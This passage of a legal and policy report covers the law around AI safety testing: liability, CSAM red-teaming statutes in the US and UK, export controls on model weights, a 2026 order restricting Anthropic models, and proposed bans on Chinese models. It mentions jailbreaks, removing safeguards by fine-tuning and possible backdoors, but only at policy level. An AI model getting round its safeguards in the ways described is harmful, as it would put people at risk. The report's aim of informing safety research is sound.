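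Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and the sponsors may not have had graduate students in mind. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress, that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, and that several employees of AI companies supported it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that he was open to a temporary pause and wanted an AI agency, but thought the proposal went too far. In November Casar was promoting a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would probably not affect most tests of safeguards.

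### Who would pay

An employer can indemnify a researcher, which means it promises or is required to cover the researcher's legal costs and damages. Insurers offer similar protection for a premium.

| Group | Who would probably pay | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | The university, for work within the job | Students without a job there; side projects |
| Independent researchers | Themselves, or home insurance for some accidents | Business activities; deliberate acts; financial losses |
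| Nonprofit evaluators | The nonprofit and its insurer | Small reserves; AI exclusions in the policy |
| Company staff | The employer | Personal projects |
| Foreign labs | The employer, under local rules | Lawsuits in other countries |

California requires public employers, including the University of California, to defend most employees sued over their work and usually to pay any judgment. Private employers in the state must cover losses that staff suffer as a direct result of doing their jobs. These rules probably protect a professor who releases an altered model as part of a funded project, but they may not protect a doctoral student who posts one from a personal account over the summer.

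Insurance coverage is becoming less certain. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. A small nonprofit could pay for a liability policy and find that it doesn't cover the organisation's main activity.

Independent researchers have the least protection, but liability may not deter them the most. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when people can't pay for the harm they cause. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings has little more to fear from a $20 million judgment than from a $10 million one. A university could be made to pay either, so its lawyers have more reason to stop a risky release. The cost of defending a lawsuit has the opposite effect, because it can ruin a hobbyist who did nothing wrong. Which effect is larger depends on whether researchers mostly fear losing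 a lawsuit or being sued at all.

### Safer releases or fewer models

Liability can make developers pay for harm that would otherwise fall on strangers. Bengio and colleagues note that much of developers' risk management is voluntary, and few leading open developers had reported testing their models against malicious fine-tuning. A company that expects to pay for the harm such fine-tuning causes has a reason to run those tests first. It might hire outside evaluators, and SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit. Safety research could then grow, with more of it done by contractors who may not be free to publish everything they find.

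The same legal pressure favours those who can afford lawyers. A large company can keep records of the precautions it took and defend them in court, while a hobbyist might settle even a weak claim or take the model down. If developers respond by keeping weights private, only their own staff can study them. Meyers and colleagues asked in November what an outright ban on open models would look like (*Where the Weight Lies*, 2026).

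Most of this is still prediction. SB 1047 never took effect, so there is no evidence of whether it would have driven people out, as its critics warned, or prevented a disaster, as its supporters hoped. Nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers about liability the way Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed security researchers about legal risk in general.

At least one developer, Meta, has cited unpredictable regulation as its reason for withholding models. It kept its image-reading Llama models out of the European Union in 2024. But the dispute was mainly over data protection and the use of people's posts for training, so the case is weak evidence about liability for modified models. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss in August 2025, three days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, though a single release doesn't show how many models other companies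 withheld.

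## Tests that are themselves crimes

Researchers can usually keep malware they get a model to write without breaking the law, but a researcher who gets an image model to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may have committed a serious crime as soon as the image exists. Good intentions are generally no defence, because the offence is making or holding the image.

Running a model on one's own machine avoids most problems with hacking law, but not with laws that make the test itself a crime. Yet testing probably matters most for open models. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that many AI-generated images of child sexual abuse come from open-source models that had pictures of real abuse in their training data.

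### American law on making and keeping images

Two federal laws matter most. The child pornography statute covers images of real children, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene images of children, even if the children don't exist. Producing such an image carries five to 20 years in prison.

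The Constitution protects some of this material. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images that were neither obscene nor made using real children. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, applied the case law to AI in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (2024). Pfefferkorn's summary, *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated images but not others, such as faked pornography of teenage girls. This distinction is little help to testers, who can't know which kind of image a model will produce until it has produced one.

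Neither statute has an exception for research. Both have a defence for people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This defence can protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but not someone who makes one, because it applies only to possession.

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children who don't exist, because a 1969 Supreme Court decision protects the private possession of obscene material at home. Prosecutors say that Anderegg, a software engineer, made the images on a laptop with the open model Stable Diffusion and sent some to a minor. They also charged Anderegg with producing and distributing the images, and with transferring them to a minor. The judges had "some concerns" about where the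 old cases draw the line, but said only the Supreme Court could change it.

Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling "narrow by design". It gives researchers almost no protection, because the production charge still stands and a test of this kind produces images. The ruling also depends on the privacy of the home, so a professor in a university laboratory would have a weaker claim to protection than a hobbyist at home.

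### Red-teaming without an exception

Pfefferkorn argued in a *New York Times* op-ed, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that the law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, and that this scares companies away from testing. There is some evidence for this. Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford interviewed people at technology companies, among others, and found that legal risk was hindering this kind of red-teaming at mainstream AI developers.

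This finding is one of the few in AI research that connects legal risk to specific work people wanted to do. It concerns companies, which have the best lawyers in the field. Good legal advice may be part of why they hold back, since any competent lawyer would warn them about the five-year minimum sentence. The interviews don't show how many academics or hobbyists have given up similar work.

No US prosecution of a good-faith tester seems to have become public. But the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and state prosecutors can bring charges under their own states' laws on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Researchers who test hosted models also risk being reported to the police, because US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to a national clearing house, which passes the reports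 on. The Anderegg investigation began with such a report from Meta.

Releasing a model could also create criminal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) opens with the hypothetical arrest of a researcher for publishing a model that other people then used to make CSAM. Although this "may sound far-fetched", the paper argues that developers, researchers and company representatives can all face legal risk and can take steps to reduce it.

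The Stanford research recommends that Congress create a safe harbor for technology companies that test their models in this way. Congress doesn't appear to have passed one. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse images and limit their liability if they follow official guidance. But screening a dataset doesn't involve generating images, so the bill would do little to reduce red-teamers' legal risk.

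### How Stanford checked a dataset without holding the images

LAION-5B is a German nonprofit's public list of more than five billion captioned links to online images, compiled for training image models. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a group that studied abuse of the internet, set out to learn whether the list linked to CSAM. Thiel and Pfefferkorn later discussed the legal and technical problems in the Stanford Law School podcast *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*.

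Thiel could hold the list legally because it contained only links. Child protection organisations keep databases of digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from known abuse images. Software can compare a new image against these codes without anyone looking at it. Thiel used such a service and sent suspected matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff can lawfully examine them. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them.

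LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after using lists from child protection groups to remove 2,236 links.

The method depended on partners who are selective about whom they work with. A hobbyist could download the same list of links but would have had trouble getting the fingerprints, and would have taken a serious risk by opening the links to check. The method also depended on LAION having published its data, which most developers of open models don't do.

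Fingerprints identify images that investigators have already seen. They can show that a model learned from abuse images, but a newly generated image has no entry in the database. So this arrangement can't show what the finished model will produce, which is what worries red-teamers.

### The British scheme for authorised testers

On 12 November 2025 the British government announced that it would let approved organisations test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (UK Government, 2025) cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that gets such material taken down. The IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024, although the number of images and videos in those reports fell from 6,459 to 5,560.

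British law on child sexual abuse material covers realistic AI images whether or not the child is real. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes creating or possessing them as illegal "in all contexts". This is a little too strong, because a person charged with possession can argue that they had a legitimate reason. That defence doesn't extend to making an image. In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a case about a university lecturer, the High Court accepted that genuine research could in principle be a legitimate reason but told courts to treat such claims with scepticism. Hanson (2025) was more careful than the Institute in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, writing that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

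The scheme is now in section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, create a defence for people authorised by the minister to test technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or whether it can be used that way. Besides CSAM, the scheme can cover extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and written advice on abusing children.

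An authorisation can come with conditions and fees, and the minister can suspend or withdraw it. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that authorised testers who break the conditions might be guilty of a new criminal offence, punishable by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations but does not vote on who gets authorised.

The Act refers only to "persons", so it doesn't exclude anybody, but AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations".

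| Group | Prospects of authorisation |
| --- | --- |
| AI developers | Named in the announcement |
| Child protection charities | Named in the announcement, with the IWF as the example |
| Government staff | The memorandum expressly allows for them |
| Academics | Not excluded, but named only as experts to consult on the safeguards |
| Independent researchers | Not excluded, but not mentioned |
| Foreign labs | Not mentioned; approval wouldn't protect them from their own country's laws |

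Nobody can use the defence until the regulations exist. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and section 111 took effect on 29 June. But that section only gives the minister the power to make regulations, and there is no sign that the minister had made any by early December. A year after the announcement, British testers therefore seem to be in much the same legal position as before.

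### A new offence that reaches model weights

The same Act creates an offence that matters more for open models than for hosted ones. Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator" will carry up to five years in prison. The term means something made or adapted for creating child abuse images, and it covers information in electronic form, which would include a file of weights. The offence had not come into force by late August 2026.

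The UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that offenders adapt ordinary models to make abuse images and sell the adapted models, which were not yet illegal. It also says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act's wording supports this for developers of general-purpose models. A researcher who removes a text model's safeguards to study malware should also be safe, since that isn't adapting it to make abuse images.

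Researchers may want to study the adapted models themselves, for example to learn how offenders made them or to help hosting sites recognise copies, but downloading one would be possession. The Act has a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety researcher might try to rely on it, but would have to prove it in court. The safer route is authorisation under section 111, which covers this offence.

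Moving abroad wouldn't solve the problem for British researchers, because the offence follows UK nationals and organisations to other countries.

### Classified nuclear information

Testing whether a model can help somebody build a nuclear weapon raises a different problem, because the US Atomic Energy Act treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", because the definition doesn't depend on who produced it. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together without access to secrets. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

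Whether the law applies to a model's output is just as unsettled. The criminal penalties for sharing Restricted Data mostly require intent to harm the United States, or reason to believe that the information will harm it or help another country. A red-teamer who privately asks a model about nuclear weapons therefore faces much less legal risk than one who generates CSAM.

The greater obstacle is that outsiders can't grade the model's answers, because checking whether it has explained a secret step correctly requires knowing the secret. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2024 report on the o1 model that working without classified information limited what it could assess, and that a full assessment would need the Department of Energy's help. Experts from the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have tested Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting. By August 2025, the NNSA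 and Anthropic had built a filter that told worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

Government scientists could download an open model and test it the same way without the developer's cooperation. But a filter on the company's servers protects only a hosted model, since people who run an open model themselves can leave the filter out. American security clearances also go almost entirely to US citizens, so many of the academics and nearly all of the foreign researchers who work on open models could not take part and may never learn the results.

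### More testing by fewer people

In the cost model, legal risk deters some researchers in each group. When the test itself is a crime, the law rules out nearly everyone, so an authorisation scheme would add research rather than take it away from independent researchers. The scheme would still strongly affect who does the research, because only organisations the government approved could do it lawfully.

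Keeping that group small makes sense because the images can depict real children, a leak can't be undone, and people caught with such images have an incentive to say they were doing research. Courts would struggle to tell which of those claims were true afterwards, while an official can check a tester's security and purpose beforehand.

But a developer that tests its own model may not want to publish a bad result, and section 111 doesn't require it to. Testing is also voluntary, so a developer that would rather not know what its open model can produce doesn't have to apply. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that campaigners have called for mandatory safeguards.

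Authorising charities such as the IWF would partly solve this. A charity could test any open model it could download, including one from a foreign company unaware of the scheme. A second authorised body could then check the result on the same weights. AISI cautions that checks on the original model can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when people run models on their own machines, so testers would also need permission to examine modified versions.

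Academics could contribute without handling anything illegal if the regulations let them design studies for an authorised body to carry out, much as Thiel relied on the Canadian centre. That would probably work for a university with lawyers and an ethics board, but an independent researcher might struggle to get a reply from the authorised body.

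## Export controls

American law restricts what people may share with foreigners even when the information isn't secret. The main rules for civilian technology are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

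Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US export controls apply to all items in the United States and all American items elsewhere, apart from a list of exclusions. Most exports don't need a licence. Whether one is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items that aren't on the Commerce Control List can go to most of the world without a licence. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison, and BIS can impose civil penalties even on people who didn't know they were breaking the rules.

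### Exports, releases and deemed exports

Sending or taking an item out of the United States "in any manner," including by email or on a laptop, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a deemed export. A release can be a conversation, a message, or letting someone look at a screen that reveals the technology.

The law treats a deemed export as going to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian citizen becomes British, a release to them counts as an export to Britain, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, students and visiting scholars count as foreign persons, but green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum don't. A professor might therefore need a licence to show a controlled program to one Iranian student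 but not to another who has a green card.

Prosecutors have used export controls against an academic. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to Air Force research on drones. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The case came under the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, and a university official had warned Roth beforehand.

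Deemed exports don't include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. People can't read model weights either, so it isn't obvious whether sharing them can be a deemed export. When BIS wrote a control on weights in January 2025, it classified them as technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, also concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, and a cautious lawyer would assume that it is.

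### What the rules leave out

Two exclusions matter most to researchers. The first covers published material, which is unclassified technology or software that the public can get and pass on without restriction. Posting material on an open website counts as publishing it. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher sends to a foreign co-author, journal reviewer or conference organiser, provided the researcher intends it to become public if accepted.

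Some open models have restrictive licences, but these mostly limit how people use the model. Meta lets people redistribute Llama if they include its licence terms, so Llama probably counts as published. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, treats Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen as automatically qualifying as published.

The second exclusion covers technology and software that come from "fundamental research" and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research whose results people ordinarily publish, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may check a paper for patentable inventions or its own confidential information, but if it can veto publication for other reasons, the exclusion generally doesn't apply.

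The fundamental research exclusion covers a project's results, but not controlled technology that someone supplies for the project. If the researchers decide partway through to keep a result restricted, that result loses the exclusion and becomes subject to the EAR.

Publication doesn't remove every export restriction. Some published encryption software remains controlled, as do files ready for use in making a gun on a computer-controlled machine. BIS also restricts some help that Americans give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence. None of these exceptions mentions model weights.

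### One altered model in four stages

If a professor at an American university downloads Qwen3 and removes its safeguards by fine-tuning, the original weights remain outside the EAR because Alibaba has published them. The altered weights are a new file, and their status depends on what the professor plans to do with them.

While the professor works alone, the main ways to export the file by accident are carrying it abroad and saving it on a foreign server. BIS doesn't count either as an export if the file has suitable end-to-end encryption and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

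A student from Brazil then joins the project on a visa. If the team intends to publish the weights, the research exclusion should cover them. If the team has decided the weights are too dangerous to release, giving the student the weights is probably a deemed export to Brazil. The export probably doesn't need a licence, because nothing on the control list obviously covers a chatbot without safeguards.

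The answer is less clear if the professor has trained the model to attack computers or answer questions about weapons. An article in Just Security argues that today's best models can probably generate technical information that export rules control. A student who reads such an answer might be receiving controlled technology, unless the information is already public. Showing the answer to another foreign researcher could be a second regulated transfer, called a "deemed re-export". Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* gives similar examples, but says most university research doesn't involve deemed re-exports.

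Next, a lab in Singapore asks the professor for the weights to repeat the experiment. Sending them is an ordinary export, and calling them object code wouldn't change that. If the lab's researchers are co-authors and the weights will be published with the paper, the publication exclusion probably applies. If the professor wants only a few trusted labs to have the weights, someone has to check whether the weights are on the control list, whether the lab is on a restricted-party list, and whether it might do military work. A large university has staff who do this, but a hobbyist may not know about these checks.

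Finally, the professor posts the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The weights are now published and outside the EAR, so the professor no longer has to check who gets them. Some of the people who download them couldn't lawfully have received the same file privately the day before.

Export controls exempt published information, so it can be legally safer to give a dangerous model to everyone than to three careful colleagues. The exemption exists because controlling information that everyone already has achieves little, and requiring a license to publish would raise free-speech problems. But it conflicts with negligence law, under which a court may see sharing the weights only with other researchers as a sensible precaution. A download page where the uploader approves each request falls between public release and private sharing, and probably doesn't count as publication if the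 uploader turns people away.

Nobody appears to have been penalised for exporting an altered open model, and the usual cost is probably paperwork and delay. That cost depends on how each group normally works:

| Group | How well the exclusions fit its work |
| --- | --- |
| Academics | Well, if they plan to publish |
| Independent researchers | Well for public posts; badly for files swapped in private groups with members abroad |
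| Nonprofit evaluators | Badly, if a contract lets a developer block publication |
| Company staff | Badly for proprietary work |
| Foreign labs | Well for public weights; an unpublished American file stays under the rules when they pass it to a third country |

### What happened in computer security

Security researchers have already been through a dispute over export controls. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries coordinated such controls, added tools related to "intrusion software" to its control list. The members wanted to stop companies in Europe that had been selling spyware to repressive governments.

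The new text controlled the products that people use to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The omission was supposed to spare researchers, but an explanation of how to exploit a new flaw can also be technology for developing intrusion software.

In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. BIS planned to refuse most applications for products that supported attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor. A company might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with its own foreign engineers. Researchers and technology companies submitted hundreds of pages of objections, and BIS agreed to start again.

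Japan had already adopted the controls. That September HP withdrew as sponsor of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers break into phones for prize money and hand over their methods so phone manufacturers can fix the flaws. The organiser, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules. A smaller contest went ahead, and a researcher from the Chinese company Qihoo 360 broke into an Android phone. Trend Micro, which had bought the HP business behind the contest, sponsored it the following year.

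In this case HP, which had expensive lawyers, dropped out, while individual researchers still took part. HP also had more to lose because it handled the exploits and the money. In the cost model, the burden of legal advice falls mostly on hobbyists, but good advice can also persuade a rich company to leave.

Researchers can also withhold more than the law requires. In 2015 Grant Willcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, left some exploits out of his dissertation, citing the Wassenaar rules. The rules exempt information in the public domain, so publishing the exploits may have been the safer choice. Neither of these two incidents shows how many researchers changed their plans.

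Wassenaar's members amended the text in December 2017 so that the controls on technology no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or to responding to a cyberattack. BIS published an American version on October 21, 2021, more than six years after its first attempt. The rule's new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, allows many exports without an individual licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. Morrison Foerster still expected the rule to add "considerable complexity" for the security community in *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items*.

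An AI rule couldn't simply copy the disclosure exemption, which protects people who report a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it. The developer of an open model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a researcher may also need to warn users and hosting sites.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

BIS's first control on model weights did not cover open models. It was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which mostly concerned chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the rule excluded open models of any size.

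*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that this and two other exemptions made the control on weights "largely symbolic". That seems right for people who study open models. The rule mattered more to companies that wanted to move their private weights between countries.

In May 2025, BIS announced the rescission of the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, but it didn't remove the text. A section on model weights was still in the regulations on August 17, 2026. Sources give different, partly correct accounts of the rule's status. The Harvard Law Review essay says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

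The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule in November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also states that BIS had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control category for model weights is gone. For about eighteen months before the rescission, a university official who looked up the regulations would have found a control that the government had promised not to enforce.

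The November rule also restricts chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 is enough for many experiments on small open models. But the rule can count linked data centres together, and a host near the limit might find it easiest to turn small Chinese customers away. Morrison Foerster suggests that the industry consider commenting on both the limit and how the total is calculated.

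### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both hosted models. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. It applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

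According to Mayer Brown, a US company had earlier told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and could reach its full hacking abilities. *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (Masnick, 2026) names the company as Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

People disputed what the researchers had found. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding and said that other public models could do the same things. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that at least one security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. Another report, from a single source, said that officials were also worried about a Chinese-linked group's access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern.

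Two weeks later, a second letter let Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees use Mythos again. It didn't mention Fable. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Customers got the models back on July 1.

The main legal objection is that using a hosted model isn't an export, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Mayer Brown says three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of software as outside the rules unless the user also received technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests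 that BIS didn't already have it.

The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The Harvard essay compares this with reconstructing source code from object code. People can sometimes do that with a lot of work, yet BIS doesn't treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export.

The letter also used a regulation about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, to restrict all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented.

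Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on June 23. The company is American and has developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (MLex, 2026, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*). The department lifted the controls a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on these arguments. Whether access to a hosted model is an export remains unsettled.

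An "is informed" letter under these rules can cover only items that are subject to the EAR, so it shouldn't apply to weights that are already public. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used the publication exclusion. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic had sold access to the models but not published their weights. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models such as Qwen and gpt-oss.

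Open models are more exposed to such a letter before release, while their weights are still private, so a government that wanted to stop a release would have to act then. Hoefer describes two ways officials could decide when to act. They could ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if many other models already have it. The second approach would give officials a reason to restrict many more open releases, leaving outside researchers fewer new models to examine.

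### Foreign staff and reports of flaws

Company employees usually have better legal protection than other researchers, but that protection didn't help Anthropic's foreign staff in June. An employer can pay for a lawyer and apply for a licence, but it can't change an employee's citizenship. In the cost model, the employer's share of the cost matters little when the employee isn't allowed to use the AI model.

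A long restriction on foreign staff could remove many experienced people from the work. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. The restriction wouldn't affect all of them, since the estimate is based on where they studied, not their nationality, and many will have become citizens or permanent residents.

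The directive lasted only 18 days, and nobody seems to have measured whether it made anyone change jobs. But it gave foreign researchers a reason to prefer open models, since a Canadian in California who lost access to Fable could still run Qwen3 on a laptop.

The episode could also make people less willing to report flaws. Someone who finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards now knows that a report might lead to a worldwide shutdown. They might tell only the developer, or nobody if their own work depends on the model. Developers might also become warier of outside testers. But Anthropic added safeguards, and a researcher who thought the model was dangerous might consider that a success.

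These are predictions. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order, but that shows only that they opposed it. A fair test of the predictions would compare how many reports outside researchers made about hosted models before and after June 2026, with open models as the comparison group. Developers hold most of the records needed for this test.

### Banning Chinese open models

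Export controls restrict what leaves the United States, but some politicians also want to restrict what comes in. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and stopped American companies from doing AI research there or with Chinese companies. The bill didn't mention open models, but downloading DeepSeek's weights seems to count as importing Chinese technology. A person who did so wilfully could have faced up to 20 years in prison. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

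Supporters of such bans worry that Chinese developers could hide backdoors in their models or make American companies depend on them. Safety researchers can study these risks, but only if they are allowed to download the models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. A ban without an exception for research would leave much of this testing to government staff and to labs outside the United States.

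The debate over open models intensified in the second half of 2026. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August argued that American leadership depends more on a strong, open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and calls policies that impede American open developers the greatest potential threat to that leadership. Both arguments are mainly economic and would allow the United States to favour its own open models over Chinese ones.

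Other writers doubt that controls would work. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer decide who leads in AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Meyers and colleagues ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open models, and what a ban would mean for countries that want to control their own technology.

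Earlier, in July 2024, another Commerce Department agency recommended against restricting exports of the open models then available, while keeping the power to act later, according to CEPA's *Curbing Code*. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* discusses draft export controls that Beijing announced, which might also reduce the supply of open models by limiting what Chinese developers release.

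A download ban would also face a First Amendment challenge. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, Americans may have a similar right to receive them. The president also cannot use the emergency powers act to block "informational materials", so a ban would probably need a new law.

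It isn't clear that weights are speech. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that source code is speech, partly because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. People don't read weights or write them by hand, so a court could easily see them as more like a machine than a text.

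Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even if it stays unsettled whether the First Amendment protects weights. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), holding that a censor must decide quickly and justify any ban in court. Similar rules for weights would help independent researchers most, since they are the least able to wait months for a licence or pay for a lawsuit.

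The government would probably argue that it was protecting national security rather than suppressing ideas. That argument succeeded in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the court relied mainly on TikTok's collection of Americans' data. A model running on a researcher's offline computer doesn't send data to China, so the government would need another reason, such as hidden flaws in the model.

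Enforcement of a ban on Chinese models would be uneven. Universities and companies keep records of their software and would probably delete the models soon after a ban. Hobbyists could keep their old copies with little chance of anyone noticing, though they would find it risky to publish what they learned. Even a narrow ban can affect academics first. Texas barred DeepSeek from government devices in January 2025, and rules like that can apply to professors at public universities who use state-owned computers, while hobbyists in Texas can still run the model at home.

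## Sanctions and restricted-party lists

Export controls depend mainly on what a researcher sends abroad, while other American rules depend on whom the researcher deals with. The US government keeps several lists of people and organisations that Americans must avoid or treat with care. The two that matter most to AI researchers are the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list and the Commerce Department's Entity List. Conference organisers and journalists have confused these lists with each other and with less restrictive ones.

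### What the two lists forbid

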